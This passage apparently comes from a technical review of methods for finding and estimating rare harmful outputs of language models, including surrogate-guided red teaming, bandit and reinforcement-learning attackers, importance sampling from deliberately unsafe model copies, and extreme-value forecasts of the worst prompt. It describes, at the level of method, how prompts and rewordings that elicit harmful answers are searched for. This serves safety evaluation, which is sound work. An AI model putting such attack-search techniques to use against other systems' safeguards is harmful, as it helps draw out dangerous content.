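Moss and colleagues propose flying a representative set of the safer approaches and comparing the runway detector's results with those from the simulator. To detect false confidence, the set would have to include approaches on which the detector found the runway in simulation.

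## Can surrogate search work on language-model prompts?

The runway detector's two settings were numbers, which have other values between them, but a prompt is a string of words, and nothing lies halfway between "garden" and "invoice". There are also far too many prompts to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten words. To use a Gaussian process, a tester first has to turn prompts into numbers so that prompts with similar numbers tend to draw similarly harmful answers.

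### Prompts as points in space

The usual tool is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A typical embedding has 768 numbers, so each prompt becomes a point in 768-dimensional space, and the kernel can use the distances between points.

Prompts that are close in meaning can differ greatly in harm. "How do I pick this lock?" and "How do I stop someone picking this lock?" share a topic and most of their words, but a model might refuse only the first. Angell and colleagues found that rewording had large effects, which suggests that the harm score changes sharply between similar prompts.

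The choice of embedding matters a lot. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the same search with two kinds of embedding. The search learned faster and found more failures with embeddings from a network trained to place similar sentences together than with embeddings from BERT, an older language model without that training. In *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind project, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried four embeddings for estimating a model's error rate from 50 answers. The estimate was off by 9.0 percentage points with a 384-number embedding and by 4.3 with the best 3,072-number embedding. It was off by 6.5 with another 3,072-number embedding, so length explains only part of the difference.

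### Bayesian red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. In 2023 Lee and colleagues introduced *Bayesian red teaming*, which starts from a fixed pool of inputs, such as lines from recorded conversations or questions written by a language model. A classifier scores each answer from −1 to 1 for offensiveness, and any score above 0 is a failure. The method uses a Gaussian process on the input embeddings to predict the scores of untested inputs, and chooses among them by expected improvement.

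The search subtracts a penalty from the score of any input that shares many words and word pairs with the failures already found. The penalty grows when the failures become too alike and shrinks when they are varied enough. Because the penalty is based on wording rather than meaning, two differently worded versions of the same request count as different.

Lee and colleagues also capped the record that a new test has to beat at the failure threshold, however offensive the earlier answers were. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.7, expected improvement strongly favored a near-copy of a known failure (predicted score 0.94) over a probable new failure region (0.80). With the record capped at 0.7, the two values are 0.24 and 0.10, so the search picks the new region if the near-copy's penalty exceeds the new region's by more than 0.14.

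One version of the method tests only inputs from the pool. Another also replaces some of the words in those inputs, using a second Gaussian process to choose the replacements. The table shows how many failures each version found in BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot, with 20,000 tests. The first column of numbers gives an estimate of how many failing inputs each pool contained, calculated by applying the failure rate of random testing to the whole pool.

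| Pool | Failures in the pool | Random tests | Most offensive inputs first | Surrogate, pool only | Surrogate with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by Bloom | 8,000 | 160 | 1,560 | 2,060 | 7,820 |
| Questions written by OPT-66B | 21,000 | 840 | 8,300 | 2,280 | 14,160 |
| ConvAI2 (casual chat) | 1,300 | 220 | 960 | 860 | 8,800 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 1,800 | 560 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 8,260 |
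| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 16,000 | 5,040 | 11,440 | 10,040 | 13,040 |

The best competing method on the Bloom pool, a language model fine-tuned on failing inputs, found about 2,400 failures. The version with edits found more than three times as many, even though the competing method started with the chatbot's answers to all million inputs in the pool.

The pool-only version always beat random testing, but on three of the five pools it found fewer failures than simply testing the most offensive inputs first, which needs no surrogate. When Lee and colleagues gave the Gaussian process each input's offensiveness score along with its embedding, it matched or beat this simpler rule on every pool. On the OPT-66B pool, the number of failures found rose from 2,280 to 10,500, so the embedding alone had lacked useful information that a classifier could measure with little compute.

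The table also shows how much a pool limits the search. Empathetic Dialogues contained about 1,800 failing inputs, and the pool-only search found most of them. The version that changes words found over 8,000. But it can make only a limited number of replacements, so it can't find kinds of requests that are unlike anything in the pool.

### Hundreds of dimensions

Gaussian processes have a reputation for failing in high dimensions, mainly because points there tend to be far apart. Two random points are typically 0.58 apart in a square with sides of length 1, and 11.3 apart in a 768-dimensional cube with sides of the same length. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 1, the correlation at those distances is 0.85 in the square and about 10⁻²⁸ in the cube. Testing one point in the cube would therefore provide almost no information about another random point.

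One remedy is to increase the length scale with the square root of the number of dimensions, which brings the correlation back to 0.85. This is less necessary for embeddings than for the cube, because embeddings scaled to length 1 are never more than 2 apart, whatever their dimension. Among the successful attacks that Zymet and colleagues generated at random, the harmful requests had an average cosine similarity of about 0.16 (1 means pointing the same way), which corresponds to a distance of about 1.3. A length scale near 1 is therefore a sensible starting point, but distance still barely distinguishes most requests, because they are all about equally far apart.

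A *sparse prior* assumes that only a few dimensions matter unless the results show otherwise. This suits a simulator with 100 settings, five of which cause failures. But the individual numbers in an embedding usually don't have separate meanings, and whatever makes a prompt dangerous may be spread over hundreds of them. Lee and colleagues gave each number its own length scale, so they had to fit hundreds of length scales to at most 1,000 results.

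*Trust regions* limit the search to a box around the best result so far. The box grows after successes and shrinks after failures. This avoids modeling the whole space at once, but most points in a box of embeddings don't correspond to any prompt. Lee and colleagues' limit on word replacements also keeps the search within a neighborhood, but one that has a fixed size and contains actual sentences. A search that stays near known failures is also poor at finding unrelated ones, so a tester would need to run several searches from different starting points.

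There is little evidence on how much these remedies help with prompts. Researchers often compress the embedding instead. Zymet and colleagues reduced each embedding from 768 numbers to 10 before searching, and Huang and colleagues used 16 in some experiments. *Chatter Attack* (2026) avoids embeddings by using a kernel that compares tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

### Learning from other models' mistakes

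In ProEval, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, Huang and colleagues use earlier models' benchmark results to set the starting mean and kernel of a Gaussian process surrogate. Many developers run the same benchmarks on model after model, and models tend to get the same questions wrong. Each question's mean is the share of earlier models that failed it. The kernel value for two questions is the covariance of their results across the earlier models.

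Suppose two of four earlier models failed questions A and B and passed C, while the other two did the opposite. Each question starts with a predicted failure probability of 0.5. A new model then fails A. With a noise variance of 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.88 for B and falls to 0.12 for C, although the tester has asked neither. The calculation doesn't use the wording of the questions.

To estimate the overall failure rate, ProEval uses *Bayesian quadrature*, which means calculating an average from a surrogate instead of from the raw results. For a benchmark of M questions, the estimate and its variance are:

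estimate = (1/M) Σᵢ μ(xᵢ)

variance = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here μ and k are the mean and covariance after the tests so far. The next test is the question that would reduce the variance most. Because the variance doesn't depend on the results, a tester can choose a batch of questions in advance and run them in parallel.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 16 models and nine benchmarks of 700 to 2,000 questions each. Five of the benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, law and questions about images. The other four concern safety, but they test the model as a moderator, which fails when it disagrees with human labels about whether something is toxic or unsafe. None of the nine measures how often a model itself writes something harmful.

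The table gives the error in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, when the tester can ask only 1% of the questions. The figures are averages over the nine benchmarks.

| Source of the surrogate | Questions chosen by the surrogate | Questions chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' results | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Embeddings, tuned on other results | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Embeddings, untuned | 10.6 | 9.2 |
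| No surrogate | n/a | 6.7 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the other models' results. With those results, the surrogate beat plain random sampling on every benchmark. With untuned embeddings, it did so on only two, and letting it choose the questions made the average error worse. The surrogate-chosen figures come from one run per benchmark, so small differences are weak evidence, but the gap between the first row and the others is large.

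In its headline result, ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer tests than competing methods to get within one percentage point of the true failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when the estimate is that close. One point is also too coarse a target for rare failures, since an estimate of zero would meet it whenever the true rate is below 1%.

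A surrogate that learns from other models' results can miss rare failures. If every earlier model passed a question, the mean and variance of its failure score are both 0. The surrogate then predicts with certainty that the new model will pass too, and no result on any other question can change that prediction. A failure that is new to this model therefore adds nothing to the estimate.

The method is also less accurate for models unlike the earlier ones. For Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, the estimate on a set of school math problems was off by 30 percentage points, compared with 6 for random sampling. Huang and colleagues recommend grouping models by their past mistakes, using only earlier models from the new model's group, and giving no estimate if that group has fewer than three members. They also prove an error bound, but it is informative only when the earlier models outnumber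 the questions. The experiments used at most 15 earlier models, too few to meet that condition, though a developer who saves thousands of versions during training might meet it.

### Finding failures with ProEval

ProEval's search for individual failures resembles level-set estimation. It considers only questions for which μ(x) + βσ(x) reaches the failure threshold, where β is a constant the tester sets, and picks the one with the highest variance. To create questions outside the pool, it prompts a language model with several promising questions to write a new, harder one with the same features. A further version assigns each new question a topic so that the generator doesn't keep repeating the same one.

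Huang and colleagues ran 100 tests per method on Gemini 2.5 Flash and repeated the experiment ten times. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions, and the surrogate used untuned embeddings. The table shows the share of tests that failed.

| Method | General reasoning | School math |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions from the pool | 17% | 7% |
| Questions from the pool, chosen by the surrogate | 48% | 30% |
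| New questions, no examples | 30% | 7% |
| New questions, random examples | 22% | 6% |
| New questions, examples chosen by the surrogate | 40% | 28% |
| The same, with assigned topics | 26% | 31% |

The embeddings that gave poor estimates of failure rates still helped find failures, probably because that only requires ranking the questions better than chance. Assigning topics did more harm than good on the reasoning questions. It lowered the failure rate below that of a generator with no examples and raised the diversity score, which has a maximum of 1, only from 0.71 to 0.74.

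These failures of ordinary competence are common, occurring on 7% to 17% of random questions. Huang and colleagues didn't use the failure search to look for safety failures, and their results don't show that it could find a harmful answer that occurs once in 100,000 prompts.

### When the judge is wrong

Reading 20,000 answers by hand is impractical, so these searches rely on an automated judge, and its mistakes become part of the harm score. Random testing of the Bloom pool found a failure rate of 0.8%. If the judge had wrongly flagged just 0.4% of harmless answers, about half of those failures would have been false alarms.

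A directed search can amplify a judge's errors, just as it exploits errors in a simulator. If a judge tends to flag medical vocabulary, the surrogate predicts high scores for medical prompts and the search runs more tests there. If the judge misses a failure, the surrogate predicts less harm for nearby prompts and the search runs fewer tests there. The noise term in a Gaussian process offers little protection because it treats errors as independent, while a biased judge makes the same mistake each time. Importance weights don't help either, since they correct only for how the tester chose the prompts.

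Lee and colleagues suggest raising the threshold to reduce false alarms, or paying people to score a limited number of answers. ProEval's generated questions have a similar weakness, because the model that writes each question also supplies the answer used for grading. Four of the researchers checked 80 questions by hand and found that eight of the supplied answers were wrong. On five of those questions, the model under test had made the same mistake, so its wrong answer was counted as correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are underestimates. However, one of the math failures they print is on a question about dividing 85 jelly beans equally between two bowls, which has no clear correct answer.

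### Bandits, trained attackers and grids

Most recent work on automated red teaming uses methods other than surrogate search. One is a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, balancing those that have worked against those it has barely tried. Zymet and colleagues, at the bank Capital One, used one to choose pairs from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 known ways of disguising a request, about 670 million possible pairs in total. A separate language model turns each chosen pair into a prompt.

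This method resembles Bayesian optimization in using Thompson sampling, but it uses a small neural network instead of a Gaussian process, which would be slow to fit to so many results. In 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B, random pairs succeeded 8.8% of the time, while the bandit succeeded 15.5% of the time when set to explore widely and 45% when set to exploit what had worked. The 4,500 successes from exploiting covered only 1,052 different requests, while the 1,552 from exploring covered 1,321. In *Red-Bandit* (2025), the bandit chooses among broad styles of attack, so the success rates it learns also show which styles work best against a model.

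*Reinforcement learning* trains an attacking language model to write the prompts itself, rewarding it whenever the judge flags an answer. It needs no pool of prompts, but the attacker tends to repeat a few easy failures. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) therefore regularly retrains the target to refuse the prompts found so far. Those prompts stop earning a reward, so a fresh attacker has to find different ones. The paper compares this method with training the same attacker against an unchanging target. It retrains one copy of the target on each attacker's prompts, then tests each attacker on the copy retrained against the other. The *Active Attacks* prompts succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the other attacker's prompts. The method requires permission to retrain the target, which an outside tester usually lacks.

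In *quality-diversity search*, the tester defines in advance which prompts count as different. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) use a grid of 14 categories of harm by 11 styles of attack, and keep the most harmful prompts found for each of the 154 cells. They argue that a large distance between embeddings doesn't guarantee a different kind of attack. Their method filled about 28% more of the grid than earlier methods. Empty cells show the tester where to look next, but the grid has no cells for failures outside the named categories.

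| Method | Main goal | Tests of the target | Source of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (surrogate) | Many failing inputs | 5,000 to 20,000 | Penalty for repeated wording |
| Huang and colleagues (surrogate) | A failure rate, or failing questions | 7 to 20 for a rate, 100 for failures | Uncertainty and assigned topics |
| Zymet and colleagues (bandit) | Many successful attacks | 10,000 | Random draws, no reuse of successful pairs |
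| Yun and colleagues (reinforcement learning) | Prompts for safety training | At least one per training step | Retraining the target |
| Wang and colleagues (quality-diversity) | A full grid of attacks | At least about 10,000 | Separate storage for each cell |

The success rates of these methods aren't comparable because the targets, judges and starting material all differ. Only ProEval estimates how often a model fails, and its estimate applies to the questions in a benchmark, not to what people ask a chatbot. The other methods produce collections of failing prompts, which are useful for retraining a model but don't show how often users will send similar prompts.

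The case for surrogates is strongest when each test takes a lot of time or computation. Zymet and colleagues' 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B took 100 to 120 hours of GPU time, or about 40 seconds each, including the attacker and the judge. At that speed, a developer can use a method that wastes tests. If each test required an AI agent to work for an hour, or an expert to grade the answer, most testers could not run 10,000. Huang and colleagues suggest using ProEval for evaluations in which simulated users interact with an agent, although their own experiments used single questions.

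## How can rare harmful outputs of language models be measured?

How often a chatbot fails in use depends on both the prompts people send and the answers the model happens to give. If r(x) is the elicitation probability of prompt x, meaning the chance that one answer to it is harmful, then

failure probability = Σ p(x) · r(x)

where the sum covers every possible prompt. The total can be tiny because the dangerous inputs are unusual, as with Chatbot A in the earlier example, or because the dangerous outputs are unusual, as with Chatbot B.

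Importance sampling is much easier for unusual outputs than for unusual inputs. Sampling unusual inputs requires a formula for p(x), the probability of each input, and nobody has one for the inputs real users send. But a language model calculates a probability for every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the exact probability of the whole answer. A tester with access to these probabilities can fix the prompt, draw answers from a proposal distribution and calculate every importance weight exactly.

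### Unusual inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses artificial inputs, so it doesn't need a formula for the distribution of real ones. It defines *low probability estimation* as the task of estimating how often random inputs from a known distribution give an output with some property, when random testing is too slow.

Wu and Hilton studied transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. Each model always picks the most likely next token, so all the randomness is in the input. The inputs are strings of independently drawn tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and the rare event is the model picking one particular target token next. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and input distribution, and chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one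 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random testing would average less than one hit even for the most common target.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. The first makes input tokens more likely if they tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The second takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The second method did better on larger models, and the first did better on smaller ones.

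The alternative is *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't need to find an input that triggers the target output. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the final activations for n random inputs and splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial sets of activations. The estimated probability of the target output is the share of these sets that would produce it. This estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

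Importance sampling beat QLD, and both beat random testing. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when the search can't find a triggering input. Their example is a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives that code a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

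Their setting is very different from that of a working chatbot. Real prompts aren't strings of independent tokens, and a developer worried about a single output token could block it.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied a form of subset simulation to the activations of the same models. Their harm score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the event occurs when the harm score is above zero. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, drew a population from it, and raised the threshold in stages. Activations suit this kind of sampling because, unlike words, they can change by arbitrarily small amounts. But the fitted distribution only approximates the real one, and some activations drawn from it may not correspond to any text.

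For the rarest targets, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero, while QLD's estimates were too high. Parulekar and Liu's estimates were centered closer to the truth, but their errors varied more from one target to another.

### Unusual outputs

Angell and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and studied the answers. Every model they tested showed an increase similar to the one described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 1.6% to 74%. The table gives the share of the 313 harmful requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

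| Model | One deterministic answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures don't mean that the models often give harmful answers, because even a request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted in the last column. But a small test can rank models in the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but looked worse after about 1,000 answers.

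Repeating this test takes 3.13 million answers per model. To need fewer, Angell and colleagues drew answers from a copy of the model that they had deliberately made less safe, and corrected for the difference with importance weights. They chose this copy from several by using the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests. The least safe copy may not be the best choice, because it may produce harmful answers that the original would almost never write.

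Angell and colleagues' estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Their evidence doesn't extend much below that level, because 10,000 ordinary answers would contain only about one failure at that rate. They also excluded from the comparison any request for which brute force found no harmful answer, and failures are rarest on those requests.

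This matters for their most striking result, on the effect of rewording requests. They had Grok-3 rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹². For the most harmful rewording it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 300 million times higher. Ordinary sampling can check the higher figure, and in general it agreed with the estimates for the riskiest rewordings. It can't check the lower figure, which may be correct, or may be too low because the copy rarely produced the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give.

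### Forecasting the worst prompt

Because wording matters so much, a developer needs estimates for many prompts, including ones nobody has sent yet. If a fraction F of prompts have an elicitation probability at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of prompts exceed the level, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 will. Angell and colleagues applied this formula to 30% of their rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

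A test of 900 prompts can't directly measure a level that only one prompt in 90,000 exceeds. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to it using *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maximums. They convert each elicitation probability r into a score:

ψ = −log(−log r)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ is nearly a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the fraction to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed, and reversing the conversion gives its elicitation probability:

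ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

rₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n. If r is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor. For example, if the fitted line gives 10⁻⁶ for the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000, that factor is two-thirds. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

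Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 requests. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the target model would output one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to compute. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

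Across all test sizes tried, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

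The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may start using it in new ways. The extrapolation also needs some test prompts with a nonzero probability of eliciting the harmful output. Chatbot A never fails except on one prompt, so a test that misses that prompt records an elicitation probability of zero for every prompt and leaves no tail to extrapolate.

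Jones and colleagues argue that an optimizer searching for the worst prompt can overstate the risk by finding failures too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss real risks if it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck at a local maximum. They recommend weighing evidence from forecasts and searches together, since the two methods depend on different assumptions.

### Reallocating effort between unfinished answers

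Several methods from 2026 try to measure rarer outputs. One of them, *weighted ensemble sampling*, doesn't require changing the model or training a new one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers to the same prompt with equal weights. They pause every few tokens and group answers that seem similarly likely to become harmful. They then copy answers in small groups that seem more likely to become harmful, drop some answers from large groups, and divide each group's total weight equally among its remaining answers.

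Suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished stories are cheerful and 10 have turned hostile. The tester generates 500 continuations from each group, giving each cheerful one a weight of 0.00198 and each hostile one a weight of 0.00002. The hostile group gets half the computing effort but still counts for 1% of the total weight. The estimated probability of a harmful output is the combined weight of the harmful continuations, and this estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups.

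The method still needs good groups to be efficient. Liu and colleagues found that the harm score of a partial answer didn't predict harm well enough early on, so their better versions first group answers by similar activations and later by harm score. In one test, a small story-writing model had a 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ chance of continuing a prompt in a toxic way. With 14,336 answers per run, the best version estimated this chance about as precisely as ordinary sampling with twice as many answers.

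They compared it with Angell and colleagues' method and with *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, which Stephen Zhao and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo trains a helper function to predict from an unfinished answer whether the full answer will have the desired property, then concentrates on the promising ones. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ between runs, and those from Angell and colleagues' method had 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Both were worse by this measure than ordinary sampling with the same budget, which would have 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. But about 84% of ordinary runs would find no toxic story, while each of these two methods returned zero in only about one run in eight or nine.

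The true probability in this test is also uncertain. It was estimated from about a million ordinary answers, which would contain only 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is about 28%.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when a developer changes the definition of harm after testing. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story prompt and reused the old samples. The two competing methods underestimated the new probability by about 60%, because they had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The weighted-ensemble estimates were off by at most about 14%.

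### One in a billion, for tokens

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measure much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model until the event becomes common, then using the copy as the proposal distribution. Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to prepare their copy, and these are hard to get when failures are extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead train on a continuous signal related to the event, so they can start before the copy has produced any failures.

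Their main difficulty is *under-coverage*, their name for the earlier problem of a proposal distribution that rarely produces some of the failures. Let s be the share of the copy's answers that fail, and let D measure how much the copy's mix of failures differs from the original's. After N answers, the squared relative error averages

(1/N) · [(1 − s)/s + D/s]

If half of the answers fail and the mix is perfect (D = 0), 100 answers give a relative error of 10%.

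Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 0.5 in a million. The copy fails the first way half the time but the second way only once in a million answers. In most runs of 1,000 answers, the tester sees about 500 failures, all with the same small weight, and estimates a failure probability of 0.5 in a million, which is half the true probability. About one run in 1,000 includes the second kind of failure, and its estimate is about 500 times too high. A tester who does only one run has no warning that the estimate is wrong.

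Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by penalizing the copy for moving too far from the original, and they strengthen the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven. They acknowledge that evenly spread weights can't prove that the copy covers failures it has never produced.

The tests covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token anywhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. The model computes the probability of that token at every step, which made it possible to calculate a reliable reference value even for events that almost never happen. For 50-token outputs and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 outputs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference value, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. With the training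 of the copy included, the method was about 950 times more efficient.

Events that required several tokens were harder to measure. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the method reduced the number of answers needed by up to 196-fold and total computation by up to 11-fold. For events more common than about one in 10,000, training the copy took more computation than it saved. Harmful answers would probably be even harder to measure, because they can take many forms and have no obvious token to promote.

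Yang and colleagues also tested a method by Jake Dorman and colleagues that repeatedly edits whole answers and keeps the changes that bring them closer to the event. With slightly more computation, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

The methods differ greatly in the access they require and in how thoroughly researchers have checked them.

| Method | Source of rarity | Access needed | Rarest event checked |
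|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe copy (Angell and colleagues) | Answers | Model weights | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Answers | Token probabilities and a trained helper | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Answers | Unfinished answers and activations | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Answers | Weights and permission to retrain | About 1 in a billion |
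| Multilevel sampling of activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs | Activations and output layer | About 1 in a billion |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts and answers | Repeated answers, or token probabilities | Worst of 90,000 prompts |

Forecasting is the only method in the table that an outside tester could use through an ordinary chat interface, and the tester would need many answers to each prompt. The one-in-a-billion results are for tokens, not harmful advice, so they don't show that anyone can measure a dangerous answer that rare.

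### How to score an estimate

Suppose the true probability is one in a million and three methods estimate ten in a million, one in ten million and zero. Which is worst depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1

where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. It depends only on the ratio between the two, so it treats a tenfold error the same way at any level of rarity. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

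Parulekar and Liu proposed a replacement in July 2026, the *shifted-power Bregman loss*:

loss = p^(α−2) · ∫ (u − p)(u + ε)^(−α) du, from u = p to u = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, it penalizes overestimating and underestimating by the same factor about equally, and at higher values it penalizes underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

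The table scores the three estimates, using the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu chose for their main comparisons.

| Scoring rule | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Squared error in powers of ten | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 1.4 | 6.7 | infinite |
| New loss, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | about 1,065 |
| New loss, α = 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | about 3 million |

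Squared relative error barely penalizes a method that always returns zero. The new loss penalizes it more, but a few zeros can dominate a method's average score, and the size of their penalty depends on the choice of ε.

Parulekar and Liu also wanted a *proper* scoring rule, one under which testers score best by reporting their honest best estimate. Suppose a tester thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷. The expected number of failures depends on the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, but under squared error in powers of ten the best report is 10⁻⁶, about five times lower. Under the new loss, the best report is the average if the factor p^(α−2) is left out, or if α = 2, which makes the factor equal to 1. The factor makes errors comparable across levels of rarity, but when α is below 2 it also gives more weight to the lower possibility. With α = 1.5, the best report in this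 example is again 10⁻⁶.

Which method performed best depended on α. With α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD had a lower loss than their method because QLD tends to overestimate. A method that overestimates may be better for deciding whether to release a model, but estimates without that bias would be more useful to a developer deciding which of many possible failures to fix first.

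Yang and colleagues score a method by the error, in powers of ten, that 95% of its estimates stay within. They argue that an average of squared errors is unreliable because it can depend on huge overestimates too rare to appear in a few hundred runs. Their measure avoids this problem by ignoring the worst 5% of runs. In the example with two kinds of failure, nearly every estimate is half the true value. This is an error of only 0.3 powers of ten, so the method would score well even though it almost always misses one kind of failure.

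## Why does a search miss a separate failure region?

Using earlier results to choose the next test saves effort only when those results are informative about the remaining failures. Sometimes they lead the search away from those failures. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives several examples, each with only two settings to vary, in which subset simulation moves toward the wrong region and returns a failure probability that is far too low.

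### A score that points the wrong way

In one example, the settings u₁ and u₂ each follow a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if u₁ is above 5 or u₂ is below −4. The first condition has probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ and the second 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, so the failure probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from the second condition. The two failure regions overlap where both conditions hold, but a configuration falls there only about nine times in a trillion, so they are separate for testing purposes.

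An obvious limit-state function takes the smaller of the two safety margins:

g = min(5 − u₁, 4 + u₂)

The margins are 5 and 4 at the center of the distribution. Subset simulation keeps the configurations with the lowest g and samples near them, so it moves toward u₂ = −4 and gives the expected estimate of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

Breitung then replaces the margin 4 + u₂ with a logistic curve:

1/(1 + exp(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 0.5

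The curve is zero at u₂ = −4, positive above it and negative below it, so the same configurations fail. Breitung reports that subset simulation now converges on the point (5, 0) and estimates a failure probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low.

The formula as printed would not produce this effect. The curve never rises above 0.5, while 5 − u₁ is close to 5 for ordinary configurations, so the smaller value is nearly always the curve, and following it still leads to u₂ = −4. A scale factor is probably missing. Multiplying the curve by 20, which again leaves the failures unchanged, produces the effect. A configuration with u₂ = −3 then has a margin of 7.6 on that side, so g is 5 − u₁, just as it would be at u₂ = 0. In a first batch of 500, the 50 configurations with the lowest g almost all have u₁ above 1.3. A configuration can be among them because of u₂ alone only if u₂ is below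 −3.6, and about 7% of batches contain one. All later batches are generated from those 50 configurations, so the search usually moves toward u₁ = 5.

A search could also miss a failure region when testing a car whose harm score is based on the gap to the nearest obstacle. If the car brakes late, the gap shrinks steadily as conditions get worse, long before there is a collision. The gap may not shrink this way when the failure is a camera that loses pedestrians only when the sun is very low. A search that ranks tests by the gap will therefore concentrate on the braking problem, even if the camera problem would cause more collisions.

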